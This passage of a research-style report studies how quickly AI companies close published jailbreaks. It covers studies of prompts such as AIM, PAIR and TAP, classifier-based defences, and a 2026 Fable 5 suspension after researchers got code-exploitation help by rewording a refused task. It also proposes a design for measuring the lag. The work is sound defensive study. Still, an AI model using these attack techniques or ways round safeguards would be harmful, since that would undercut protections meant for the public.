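A jailbreak can also make a model answer far fewer questions than it would without one. Meta's Llama 3.1 answered 39% of the questions when asked plainly, but almost none when they were combined with AIM, another popular prompt from JailbreakChat. Chu and colleagues suggest that the developer had trained the model to recognise the jailbreak text. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, answered nearly every question with the same prompt, so its developer apparently hadn't tried to block AIM, which had been public for at least 11 months. The lag therefore has to be measured separately for each company.

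After the February switch, success rates on GPT-3.5 kept varying slightly, although the version name stayed the same. Chu and colleagues guessed that OpenAI was still making small, unannounced changes. That is reasonable, but the judge's errors could also cause small variations. In a check of 640 answers, the judge disagreed with the majority of three human annotators about 5% of the time.

### Newer versions are not always harder to jailbreak

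If companies fix jailbreaks mainly by releasing new models, comparing successive versions should show the fixes. *Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for three families of models. The journal article appeared in March 2026, but most of the versions it covers are from 2023 and 2024. It shares several authors with *JailbreakRadar*, so the two studies are not fully independent.

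| Model | Versions compared | Result against jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0613, 1106, 0125 | The middle version resisted best |
| GPT-4 | 0613, 1106, 0125, 0409 | 0125 resisted best, and the newest did worst on one attack |
| GPT-4o | Three versions from 2024 | The newest resisted best |
| Llama, smallest size | Llama 1, 2 and 3 | Llama 2 resisted best |
| Qwen, about 7 billion parameters | Qwen 1.5 to 3 | Newer versions resisted better |
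| Qwen, about 32 billion parameters | Qwen 1.5 to 3 | The newest did worse than earlier versions |

The GPT-3.5 result matters most for measuring lag. Version 1106, from November 2023, resisted the attacks better than 0613, but its successor, 0125, lost some of that resistance. A tester who stopped after first seeing a jailbreak fail in November would have missed the attacks becoming more effective again, just as a single test of a Tor bridge can miss a later unblocking.

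In the two-week test, by contrast, 0125 did better than 0613 against almost every attack. The results probably differ because Liu and colleagues used only GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP, the three attacks that still worked after the February switch.

A suppression date is only meaningful for a named version, because a company may offer several versions at once. OpenAI released 1106 in November, but the default for GPT-3.5 remained 0613 until 16 February. Customers who accepted the default therefore kept the weaker version for more than three months after a better one became available. For GPT-4, the default was also the version that did worst against two of the three attacks. An attacker can choose the weakest version for as long as the company offers it.

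Liu and colleagues also ran weekly tests from late January 2024, using ordinary classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, because they lacked the time to repeat every jailbreak attack. GPT-3.5's results on several of these tasks changed markedly between 12 and 19 February, which matches the date of the switch, while GPT-4's hardly changed. Such a task would make a good control in a jailbreak experiment, because a sudden change in its results suggests that the provider has replaced the model, even without an announcement.

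Models may gain and later lose resistance to jailbreaks partly because safety training can make them worse at other tasks. When the researchers trained a small Qwen model on about 20,000 safety examples, it resisted all three attacks better but did worse on three of the classification tasks. If a developer later restored performance on such tasks, the model might lose some of its resistance. This is a guess about large commercial models, because the researchers couldn't see how they were trained.

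### How quickly does an old detector go stale?

Piet and colleagues trained a detector on jailbreaks and harmless requests from the first month of their 2023 data, then tested it, unchanged, on the next nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

Most of the later jailbreaks still looked enough like the early ones for the detector to catch them. The attacks also changed gradually enough that the detector could keep up by retraining every week on its own labels. With 0.1% of harmless requests wrongly flagged, weekly retraining cut the share of jailbreaks missed over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%. Having people label the new examples did not reduce it further.

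The numbers probably overstate how well the defender does. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks came from a simulation. Each day, the researchers drew ten prompts from a set of only 76, according to their popularity on JailbreakChat. They also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector and weren't trying to evade it. They expected the weekly retraining to fail against entirely new kinds of attack, and built a second system to look for them.

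The study doesn't measure any company's lag, because the detectors belonged to the researchers and never protected a public product. It does suggest that updating a separate classifier every week is technically feasible. But Piet and colleagues think the main model's safety training is often months or more behind the latest attacks, because the model is so expensive to retrain. They didn't measure that delay, though the GPT-3.5 results are consistent with it.

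Even in a dataset designed around time, researchers have to judge when a prompt first appeared. For the prompts from JailbreakChat, they ignored everything before the day a prompt's votes peaked and treated that day as its first appearance. That makes sense for modelling what ordinary users send, but measuring the lag from that day would leave out the weeks when a small group already knew the prompt.

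### Seven months after a Reddit post

In May 2025, *Dark LLMs* (Fire, Elbazis and colleagues, Ben-Gurion University of the Negev) reported that a jailbreak method posted on Reddit over seven months earlier still worked on many of the leading models tested, including commercial ones.

The researchers then developed the method into a more general jailbreak, which worked on nearly all the models. Only the first result is about lag, since the companies couldn't have read the extended version on Reddit. When they reported the problem, several companies didn't reply, and others said it fell outside their bounty programmes.

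For the vulnerable models, the lag was more than seven months, unless a company had blocked the method and later let it through again. Statisticians call a lower bound like this a censored observation, because the event being timed had not happened by the last test. We can infer even less about the models that resisted, because a company might have blocked the method within a day or after six months, or the model might never have been vulnerable.

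Fire and colleagues also don't name the vulnerable models or give success rates, so nobody can follow up the most striking figure from 2025 by repeating the test to see when the method stopped working. Withholding these details may have been sensible while the method still worked.

Results like this one are also subject to selection bias, because researchers are unlikely to write a paper about a jailbreak that has stopped working everywhere. If companies blocked nine in ten published jailbreaks overnight, researchers would mostly write about the remaining tenth, and companies would look slower than they are. Correcting for this requires choosing jailbreaks when they are published, before anyone knows how long they will last.

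### A retest after publication

FAR.AI has come closer to a proper before-and-after comparison, though not for a jailbreak. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) tested whether leading models would try to persuade people of harmful ideas, such as joining a terrorist group, when asked directly. On clearly harmful topics, even the most cautious model complied about a quarter of the time.

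The team posted a preprint in June 2025 and released the test in August. In February 2026, Kowal, Timm and colleagues reported results for newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 now almost never complied. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, up from 35% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

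FAR.AI's *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* reports that the researchers had told Google about the extreme cases, and that Google quickly started work on a solution for future models. That work may not have reached Gemini 3 Pro in time. Either way, the date a company starts work on a fix is a poor measure of when the behaviour stops.

It is hard to attribute the improvement at OpenAI and Anthropic to the publication. Both companies' models had already been getting better on this test, and the new models differed from their predecessors in many other ways. Without a comparable unpublished behaviour to measure against, we can't tell how much the models would have improved anyway.

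Two measurements six months apart can also mislead when the results in between are erratic. Kowal and colleagues examined successive versions of Gemini Pro from the previous year and found that compliance swung widely from one release to the next, with no overall trend. A researcher who compared only two of those versions could conclude that Google had fixed the problem or made it much worse, depending on the pair.

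Even a single model's settings made a large difference. Gemini 3 Pro, which lets the user choose how much it reasons before answering, complied with about 90% of the clearly harmful requests on the low setting and about 25% on the high one. A tester who used the high setting might have reported a modest improvement over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which complied with 35%. Reasoning settings made no difference for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, so a tester couldn't apply the same correction to every company's models.

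### Public techniques in July 2026

Timm and colleagues, also at FAR.AI, made the most recent comparison. In July 2026 they tried 1,000 random combinations of 67 jailbreak components, most of them public, on each of four current models. They counted a combination as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five dangerous subjects. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

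The same kinds of attack also produced no universal jailbreaks on two of the models' predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. If these attacks ever worked on Claude or GPT models, the companies had blocked them at least one version before the newest.

Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, had a more uneven record. Using combinations chosen by experts, the researchers found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, the newer model had about as many as the older one, or more. SpaceXAI had evidently improved its protections for biological weapons, while techniques from public sources kept working in the other subjects. A test with only biological questions would have recorded a fix between the two versions and missed the jailbreaks that still worked in subjects such as cybersecurity. Tests therefore need to cover several subjects and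 report a separate lag for each.

These results can't be turned into lags because the researchers didn't date the individual components. A combination that worked in July 2026 might have used an idea from 2023 or from the previous month. The researchers also left out attacks that adapt to the target through repeated attempts, such as the automated methods that lasted best in 2024, so the zeros for Claude and GPT don't show that every public technique had stopped working on them.

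FAR.AI plans to update its results as companies release new models. Those updates would show which techniques still work after a release. But a company can also change a classifier between releases, and the researchers would then learn only that the fix came at some point between two rounds of testing.

### What each study could have timed

The bridge tests could date a block to within 20 minutes, but none of the jailbreak studies could date a jailbreak's suppression to within a week, and several couldn't date it at all. Most of the study designs below would have been far too imprecise to time a fix like Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5, which was ready within three weeks of the model's suspension.

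The last column gives the shortest lag each design could have measured if testing had begun on the day of publication. For the version comparisons by Liu and colleagues, this is the shortest gap between the dates in successive GPT version names, from 25 January to 9 April 2024.

| Study | Start date used | Interval between tests | Target | Shortest lag it could have detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
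| Shen and colleagues, 2023 data | First appearance online | No regular retests | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | None, because it measured time online |
| Piet and colleagues, 2023 data | For JailbreakChat prompts, the day votes peaked | Continuous data, averaged over 28 days | The researchers' own detectors | None, because it tested no company's safeguards |
| Chu and colleagues, 2024 tests | First test, 19 January 2024 | Two weeks | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | About two weeks |
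| Liu and colleagues, mostly 2023–2024 models | None for the attacks, only version dates | One comparison per version | GPT, Llama and Qwen versions | About 75 days |
| Fire and colleagues, 2025 | Reddit post | One test, over seven months later | Several leading models, not named | None, only whether the method still worked after seven months |
| Kowal and colleagues, 2025–2026 | Release of the test, August 2025 | About six months | GPT, Claude and Gemini, without a jailbreak | About six months |
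| Timm and colleagues, 2026 | None | One round, with current and previous versions | Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok | None, because the techniques have no dates |

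## How do AI companies close a jailbreak, and how quickly?

Outside tests have rarely shown when a company closed a jailbreak, so the best evidence on speed comes from the companies' own documents. The most detailed is Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), about the classifiers that stop some of its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When Anthropic tested its procedure for responding to new jailbreaks, creating a new classifier took 30–40 minutes and evaluating it another 1–2 hours. But the company said it could often fix a vulnerability in 1–10 days by adjusting its classifiers.

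Creating and evaluating a classifier therefore takes at most 2 hours and 40 minutes, about a ninth of the time for a one-day fix and a ninetieth of the time for a ten-day fix. Anthropic doesn't break down the remaining time, but some of it must go to noticing the jailbreak, deciding whether it matters and releasing the update. The delays in China's firewall, too, probably came mainly from the steps that needed a person.

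### From the first report to the release

A company first has to learn that the jailbreak exists. In 2025 Anthropic paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks, and hired contractors to watch public forums and black markets for others. It also ran classifiers over past conversations. These can be more accurate than classifiers that run during a conversation, because no user is waiting for them to finish. For Fable 5, the company began keeping customer data for 30 days, partly so its staff could investigate jailbreaks. Anthropic does not say how long any of these methods takes to find a jailbreak.

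Staff then reproduce the jailbreak and judge how serious it is. Anthropic says that how and when it responds depends on whether the jailbreak is widely known, how much useful detail it extracts, how much work a fix needs and how the fix would affect legitimate users. A published jailbreak should therefore get a faster response than a similar one that only a few people know. If so, lags measured on published jailbreaks would make the company look quicker than it is with private reports.

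Next the company collects or generates variants of the jailbreak, trains a classifier on them and checks how many harmless requests the new classifier blocks. Finally, it releases the update, which may reach customers on different days. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic restored it on its own services first and promised to do the same on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as quickly as possible. A tester therefore has to record which service each result came from.

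The table lists the times that Anthropic has given. They come from different documents and don't add up to a single schedule.

| Work | Time |
|---|---|
| Noticing a jailbreak | No figure |
| Reproducing it and judging its severity | No figure |
| Creating a new classifier | 30–40 minutes |
| Evaluating the classifier | 1–2 hours |
| Deploying it | Days in some cases |
| Fixing a vulnerability by adjusting classifiers | Often 1–10 days |
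| Rewriting a classifier's rules and retraining it | Several weeks, in one case |
| Developing a new kind of defence | Weeks to months |

Retraining the main model is probably slower than most of these, but Anthropic gives no figure for it.

### Learning to block a technique from one example

The short training times depend on generating variants automatically. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on six published jailbreak techniques in *Rapid Response*. They doubted that anyone could soon build a defence that resists every attack, because people had publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of release. They proposed that companies instead watch for new jailbreaks and learn to block each technique after seeing a few examples.

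In the experiment, the defender received one or more successful prompts for each technique. A language model summarised how the example worked, then wrote new prompts in the same style that asked for other kinds of harmful help. The researchers called this process proliferation and used it to generate 1,000 prompts per technique. They then compared five defences, each using the generated prompts and a set of harmless ones.

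| Defence | How it works |
|---|---|
| Regex | A language model writes text patterns, and the system blocks prompts that match them |
| Guard fine-tuning | The researchers retrain the classifier that reads incoming prompts |
| Embedding | A simple statistical model sorts prompts after software has turned them into lists of numbers |
| Guard few-shot | The classifier receives the five most similar known jailbreaks along with each new prompt |
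| Defence prompt | The system adds text to the user's prompt to neutralise the attack |

Guard fine-tuning worked best. With one example of each technique, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on new prompts of the same kind and by 93.6% on variants not covered by the examples, averaged over three models. For example, if a technique hid the request in a code, the variant used a different code. These reductions leave one in 250 of the original successes for prompts of the same kind and about one in 16 for variants.

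Text patterns also worked well on prompts of the same kind, cutting the jailbreaks' success rate more than 15-fold after one example, but they lost much more of their effect on the variants. A company that relied on them could block a published prompt within hours and appear to respond quickly, while slightly altered versions of the prompt still got through.

With guard fine-tuning, adding the full 1,000 generated prompts per technique cut the average jailbreak success rate across familiar prompts and unseen variants from 12% to 1.3%. Using a more capable model to write the prompts helped less reliably. The drop is encouraging for a company that needs to respond quickly, because it can generate the variants itself instead of waiting for attackers to write them.

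All five defences refused more harmless queries than the original system. Peng and colleagues considered the increases acceptable, and the increase from guard fine-tuning was minimal. But they had adjusted the guard's threshold to keep the refusal rate at its original level, and they took the harmless queries for training and testing from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations. They acknowledge that this shared source probably explains part of the good result. A real product would also receive harmless requests unlike any in its training data.

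Despite its name, the experiment measured how many examples a defence needs, not how long a company takes to respond. It assumed that the company could recognise a harmful answer after sending it, so it left out the time it takes to notice a jailbreak. Peng and colleagues warn that blocking jailbreaks after the fact is a poor defence if a single answer can cause great harm, and that attackers who know about the method might design attacks to evade it.

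Anthropic later tried the approach on about 16,000 prompts from red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. It sorted the prompts by date, trained a classifier on variants generated from the first half and tested it on the second. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Splitting the prompts by date makes this test more realistic than the original. But all the prompts came from the same research project, so the later attacks probably resembled the earlier ones more than a completely new jailbreak would.

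On a set of advanced biology questions, Anthropic found that the share wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The same increase might be hard to detect in everyday conversations, where few people ask about advanced biology. The company thought that adding harmless biology examples to the training data could reduce the number of questions wrongly blocked, but this would mean another round of work before release.

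### Changing a classifier without retraining the model

Anthropic's classifiers follow a written list of rules, called a constitution, for what content to allow and what to block. In an example from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the rules allow explanations of household chemicals but not help with buying restricted ones. A language model writes example requests and answers for both allowed and blocked content. Software then translates and rewords these examples and adds known jailbreak techniques. The developers train the classifiers on the results.

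The output classifier scores the answer as the main model writes it, and can stop the answer partway through. If a new threat appears, the developers change the rules or add examples, then generate new training data and retrain the classifiers. They don't have to change the main model, so they don't risk making it worse at unrelated tasks.

Sharma and colleagues demonstrated this by writing a new set of rules about chemical weapons. They trained classifiers based on a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and placed them around the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The success rate of a set of jailbreaks fell from 86% to below 5%. The classifiers increased computing use by 23.7%, and the system refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary conversations.

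Participants in a bounty programme spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an earlier, far stricter prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Any company could achieve a very short lag by refusing this much traffic. A measured lag therefore means little unless the tester also reports how often the system refused harmless requests before and after the fix.

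Separate classifiers also make it harder for researchers to know what they are testing. A company can replace the classifiers around an unchanged model snapshot, so a jailbreak can work one day and fail the next. Unlike OpenAI's 2024 switch of GPT-3.5 versions, a classifier update need not come with a new version name.

Some jailbreaks result from a software error, which a developer can fix without training the model or the classifier. One participant in the bounty programme seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the cause was an error that let the system send up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer as harmful.

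One Anthropic update suggests that deciding what a classifier should block can take much longer than training it to follow that decision. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes the update, which took several weeks. The company rewrote the rules in detail, consulted internal and external experts, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still blocked dangerous requests. The update was meant to let more legitimate biology through, so the company was not rushing to stop an attack.

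### What companies have promised

In its 2025 report, Anthropic predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak for weapons requests would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. This sounds like a response time but also depends on how often such jailbreaks appear. If they don't overlap,

share of days with a working jailbreak = average lag ÷ average time between new jailbreaks

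If the lag averages five days, the prediction would hold as long as new jailbreaks appeared no more than once every 25 to 50 days, depending on which end of the range we use. A company that took a month over each fix could also fit the prediction if new jailbreaks were rare enough. Researchers could test the prediction by regularly probing known jailbreaks, but they would need to time each fix separately to measure the company's speed.

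The same report contains one firm deadline. If Anthropic learns of a change that could seriously weaken its argument that the safeguards are sufficient, a named officer must investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. Most individual jailbreaks would not trigger this rule.

In June 2026, Anthropic promised a faster response to the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids. The company will begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately "upon confirmation of severity", which it will judge on a scale it is drafting with other companies. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main channels for reports around the clock. The promise sets no limit on how long confirmation may take, so if severity is disputed, Anthropic could delay its response by days and still keep the promise.

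OpenAI gives no times for its process. Anthropic's figures all describe what the company can do, expects or intends. To check these claims, an outsider would need a record of when each real jailbreak was reported and fixed, and Anthropic's figures don't include this.

### Fable 5, from launch to return

The closest thing to such a record comes from the suspension of Claude Fable 5, because government officials, journalists and users all recorded dates. Times in the table are in US Eastern Time.

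| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners |
| Between 9 and 12 June | Anthropic learns of a bypass found by Amazon researchers |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells US officials about it |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | The government calls Anthropic and sets a 90-minute deadline |
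| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an export control directive covering both models |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls, and Anthropic announces a new classifier |
| 1 July | Fable 5 becomes available again |

In its statements, Anthropic identified who found the bypass but didn't say when it heard about it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on 12 June, doesn't mention Amazon. The company wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that it had reviewed a report it believed to be behind the directive. On 30 June it confirmed that the report came from Amazon researchers, but again gave no date.

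*The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found the bypass while testing the newly released model, and that Amazon "promptly notified" Anthropic. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, then raised it with White House officials on 11 June, during a call arranged for another purpose, and spoke to the Treasury secretary the same day. Anthropic must therefore have received the report after the launch on 9 June and no later than 12 June, when it said it had reviewed the report.

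It isn't clear who prompted the tests. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon may not have been the only company to complain. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five others called officials on the Thursday evening and Friday morning.

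Accounts of the deadline also differ. Axios' source at Anthropic said the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. Nolan reports that officials demanded that Anthropic either fix the jailbreak or remove the models. If a fix was an option, the deadline was almost impossible to meet, because even at the fastest speeds Anthropic reported in 2025, creating and evaluating a classifier would have taken the full 90 minutes, leaving no time to deploy it.

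### A script that asked once a minute

The most precisely dated event in the case is the loss of access to the model. Willison (2026), a software developer, still had access at 9:01 p.m. and set a script to send Fable 5 a one-word greeting about once a minute. His 36th attempt succeeded at 9:57:59 p.m. The 37th failed at 9:59:00 with an error message that said Fable 5 was not available and recommended Opus 4.8. The time of the cutoff for his account is therefore known to within about a minute, whereas the bridge tests were 20 minutes apart.

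The script was precise because it only had to check whether the model answered a greeting, whereas a jailbreak's success rate has to be estimated from repeated attempts. The error message also ruled out a refusal and most ordinary faults. The log covers only one account and one way of reaching the model, but it is consistent with Axios' report that users lost access by about 10 p.m.

Because the greeting was harmless, the script tested whether the model was available and couldn't have detected a fix. The greeting would be a useful control in a jailbreak experiment. If the jailbreak and the greeting fail together, the company has probably withdrawn the model or closed the account. If only the jailbreak fails, a new safeguard is more likely.

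Anthropic took about 4 hours and 38 minutes from receiving the directive to cutting off Willison's access. Axios reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others spoke with officials after learning that the controls were coming, and these talks took up some of that time. The technical work of withdrawing a model may therefore be much quicker.

### Was it a jailbreak?

Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. She writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers gave the model code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the repairs.

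Moussouris argues that this was not a bypass, because defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day. She also argues that removing the model's ability to do this work would make it worse at defence. CyberScoop reported that dozens of security experts, including Moussouris, signed an open letter against the controls, though by her account the other signatories hadn't read the report.

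Anthropic took a position between Moussouris and the government. On 12 June it called the technique a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said that other public models could find the same minor flaws without any bypass. In a fuller account on 30 June, it added that Fable 5 had, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model the company tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. In Anthropic's view, the technique had unlocked only requests that were probably harmless and were blocked as a safety margin.

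The government objected partly to Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if the company had "moved to fix or pause access" instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. An official said hours of talks early Friday had failed to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

The two public accounts of the technique largely agree on what happened. The technique was a jailbreak, if that means any way of getting help that the safeguards are meant to refuse, because the model refused the help under one description and gave it under another. Moussouris's objection is really to the rule that made the model refuse. It is a reasonable objection, and Anthropic's comparison with weaker models supports the view that the bypass did little harm. But a tester deciding whether a jailbreak still works can only apply the company's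 rule as it stands and report separately how dangerous the help was.

Moussouris was also partly right about the drawbacks of a fix. The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic admits that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The company hasn't said how many more. Moussouris later complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders from doing their work.

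The 99% figure applies to the specific technique in Amazon's report, not to variants. Anthropic doesn't report how often that technique worked before the update, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong, but the announcement doesn't include a separate success rate from those tests.

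### One case, nine lags

The dates allow at least nine different lags, because the first column of the table gives three possible starting points and the other columns give three events that could count as the end.

| Clock starts at | Model withdrawn, 12 June | New classifier announced, 30 June | Model returns with the classifier, 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, the earliest Anthropic could have received the report, 9 June | 3 days | 21 days | 22 days |
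| Amazon's chief executive tells officials, 11 June | 1 day | 19 days | 20 days |
| Anthropic describes the technique in public, 12 June | 0 days | 18 days | 19 days |

A critic could say Anthropic took three weeks to fix a bypass, and a defender could say the public was exposed for about three days. The middle column gives only upper limits on how long Anthropic took to build the classifier, because the company may have finished it well before announcing it.

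The last starting point is the most relevant for measuring public exposure. Anthropic's statement of 12 June described the technique in general terms, and Willison quoted that description at 9:01 p.m., when he could still use the model. The description and the model were therefore public at the same time for at least 57 minutes. The overlap lasted at most about four and a half hours, because Anthropic wrote the statement after receiving the directive. By the time Moussouris's fuller account was circulating on 16 June, nobody could try the technique on Fable 5.

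The withdrawal stopped every use of the model, harmful or not, for hundreds of millions of customers, by Anthropic's count. It didn't make the model any safer. If the government had lifted the controls on 20 June and the classifier hadn't been ready, the technique would presumably have worked again at once.

Anthropic also withdrew the model only after a government order, and its return depended on government approval. On 1 July, Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reported that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and that access was beginning to return. The 18 to 22 days in the last two columns therefore include negotiation as well as engineering, and are weak evidence of how quickly Anthropic would fix an ordinary jailbreak. Since the company considered this one minor, without the order it might have taken longer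 to fix it, or not fixed it at all.

Even the new classifier may not have stopped people from getting the help, because Claude Opus 4.8, which answers the blocked requests, was among the models that Anthropic found could identify the same flaws. A tester who checked only whether the answer identified the flaws might have recorded no suppression.

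## How would one run the proxy experiment on a deployed model?

An outside team could copy most of the proxy experiment. The team would need unpublished jailbreaks, access to several companies' models, and a script that tries each jailbreak on a schedule before and after publication. The table compares the two designs part by part.

| Proxy experiment | Jailbreak experiment | What this part shows |
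|---|---|---|
| Address and port of a new bridge | Technique and exact wording of a new jailbreak | What the defender has to find and block |
| Connection attempt | Answer scored for whether it gives the refused help | Whether the block is in force |
| Ticket filed, ticket merged, testing release, public release | Private report, preprint, code, wide circulation, public benchmark | Which source the defender reacted to |
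| Test machine on a particular network | Access route: app, API or cloud reseller | Whether the block applies everywhere |
| US site, port 22, unpublished bridge | Harmless requests, unpublished variant, model on the team's own hardware | Whether something else caused the failure |
| Test every 20 minutes | Test every few hours | How precisely the team can date the block |

An API is the interface that other software uses to access a model. Cloud resellers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer some of the same models through their own services.

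The team has to measure how long the company takes to block the published wording of a technique separately from how long it takes to block variants, because people can reword a technique in many ways, while a bridge has only one address.

### Enrolling jailbreaks before publication

People about to publish a jailbreak, such as research groups preparing a paper, would have to agree to share the prompt with the team a week or two before posting it, just as Tor's developers told Fifield and Tsai about some bridges in advance. Most participants in the most sensitive bounty programmes couldn't join, because they have agreed to keep their findings secret.

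Early testing can reveal new addresses to the censor. Fifield and colleagues told the Tor Research Safety Board, which advises on the safety of Tor research, that a censor who discovered one of their test machines could watch which new addresses it contacted and block them early. If this became a problem, the researchers could wait until a ticket was public before testing a bridge. The risk is greater with jailbreaks because every test prompt goes straight to the company.

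The team must also confirm that each jailbreak works on the model being tested. Shortly after Fable 5 launched, a hacker announced a jailbreak that Anthropic said wasn't a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. A team that included it based only on the announcement might have recorded an instant fix for something that never worked. Requiring several days of successful tests before publication would prevent this.

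Jailbreaks that fail from the start still belong in the results, as a separate group. The proxy researchers faced a similar case with a bridge nicknamed LeifEricson, whose address the firewall was already blocking when they began to test its new ports. They listed the blocking dates as unknown. If half of all new jailbreaks never worked on one company's model, that would be an important result, even though those jailbreaks have no measurable lag.

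Including only famous jailbreaks in the experiment would bias the measured lags in a direction that is hard to predict. Companies probably fix widely shared prompts faster, but some prompts become famous because they keep working.

A written rule for selecting jailbreaks avoids the problem. For example, the team could include every jailbreak preprint that was posted in certain months and meets fixed criteria, along with a random sample of forum posts. It could also record how widely each prompt spread, then check whether the widely shared ones were blocked sooner.

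### Dating each publication stage

The dates on which bridge addresses entered the source code helped to show where the censor was finding them in October 2016. To run a similar experiment on a deployed model, one would need to record at least five dates for each jailbreak.

| Stage | Date to record | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Private report | When the company received it | An automated reply doesn't show that anyone read it |
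| Preprint | When the first version became public | The paper may describe the technique but leave out the prompts |
| Code | When the repository became public | Dates attached to individual files may be earlier |
| Wide circulation | When posts passed a number of views fixed in advance | There is no natural starting point |
| Public benchmark | When a benchmark that includes the technique came out | This may be months after the preprint |

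Private reports are easier to date when they go through a formal system. For example, Anthropic takes reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform many companies use to receive security reports. The person who submitted a report can share its date with the research team.

A company that ignored or never read the preprint describing a jailbreak may still fix it once the technique is in a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, to avoid a poor score. One example is *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), released in October. If the lag were counted only from the preprint, the company would appear to have taken months to react to the preprint, when it may have been reacting to the benchmark.

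The team should also record what each stage made public, because a working prompt is much more useful than a general description, both to an attacker and to a company building a fix.

### What happens in each test

For each probe, the script opens a new conversation, sends the jailbreak with a request from a fixed list, and saves the full response. The list should contain requests that the safeguards normally block but that would be harmless to answer. A judge, usually another language model, then decides whether the response gave the requested help.

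The judge has to check for useful content as well as the absence of a refusal, because a model can begin with "Sure" and then produce nothing useful. Kazakhstan's firewall similarly accepted connections and then stalled them. *JailMeter* (2026), a method for scoring jailbreaks, counts an attempt as successful only if the answer contains concrete, complete content that meets the original request.

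Each probe needs more than one attempt. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) had models answer each prompt ten times and compared the judge's scores. Most prompts got the same score every time, but nearly one in five got both the lowest and the highest possible scores across the ten answers. A team that tried such a prompt once a day could record a fix one day and a relapse the next, although nothing had changed.

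The instructions and earlier conversation that the model receives also have to stay the same. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tested three attacks on seven models and varied both. In 18 of the 21 combinations of attack and model, at least one of these settings made the attack more successful than it was with no added context. Telling the model to be casual or to act as an expert might therefore change the measured rate. The team should settle all such instructions before the first test and switch off any memory of earlier conversations.

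The judge must also stay the same for the whole experiment. If it is a commercial model, the company that runs it could change it without notice, and a stricter judge would look like a fix. A model that the team runs itself is safer. Keeping the saved answers secure would let the team score them again if it later finds a fault in the judge.

### Six controls

Each control below has a result that the team can predict, so an unexpected result helps to identify the cause of a change.

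| Control | Expected result | What it helps to rule out | Nearest equivalent in the proxy study |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plain request, without the jailbreak | Refused | The company has started to allow the request | Checking that the test network blocked a forbidden website |
| A harmless request in the jailbreak's format | Answered | An outage, a banned account or a block on the format alone | Port 22 on a bridge's address |
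| An older jailbreak that the company already blocks | Refused | Generally weaker safeguards, or a judge that is too generous | A bridge that had closed permanently |
| An unpublished variant | Works, if the company has blocked only the published wording | A fix for the whole technique | The bridge that never appeared in a release |
| The same jailbreak on a snapshot | Works, if only the default version has changed | A fix that covers every version | None |
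| The same jailbreak on an open-weight model | Works | A fault in the team's script or judge | The US test site |

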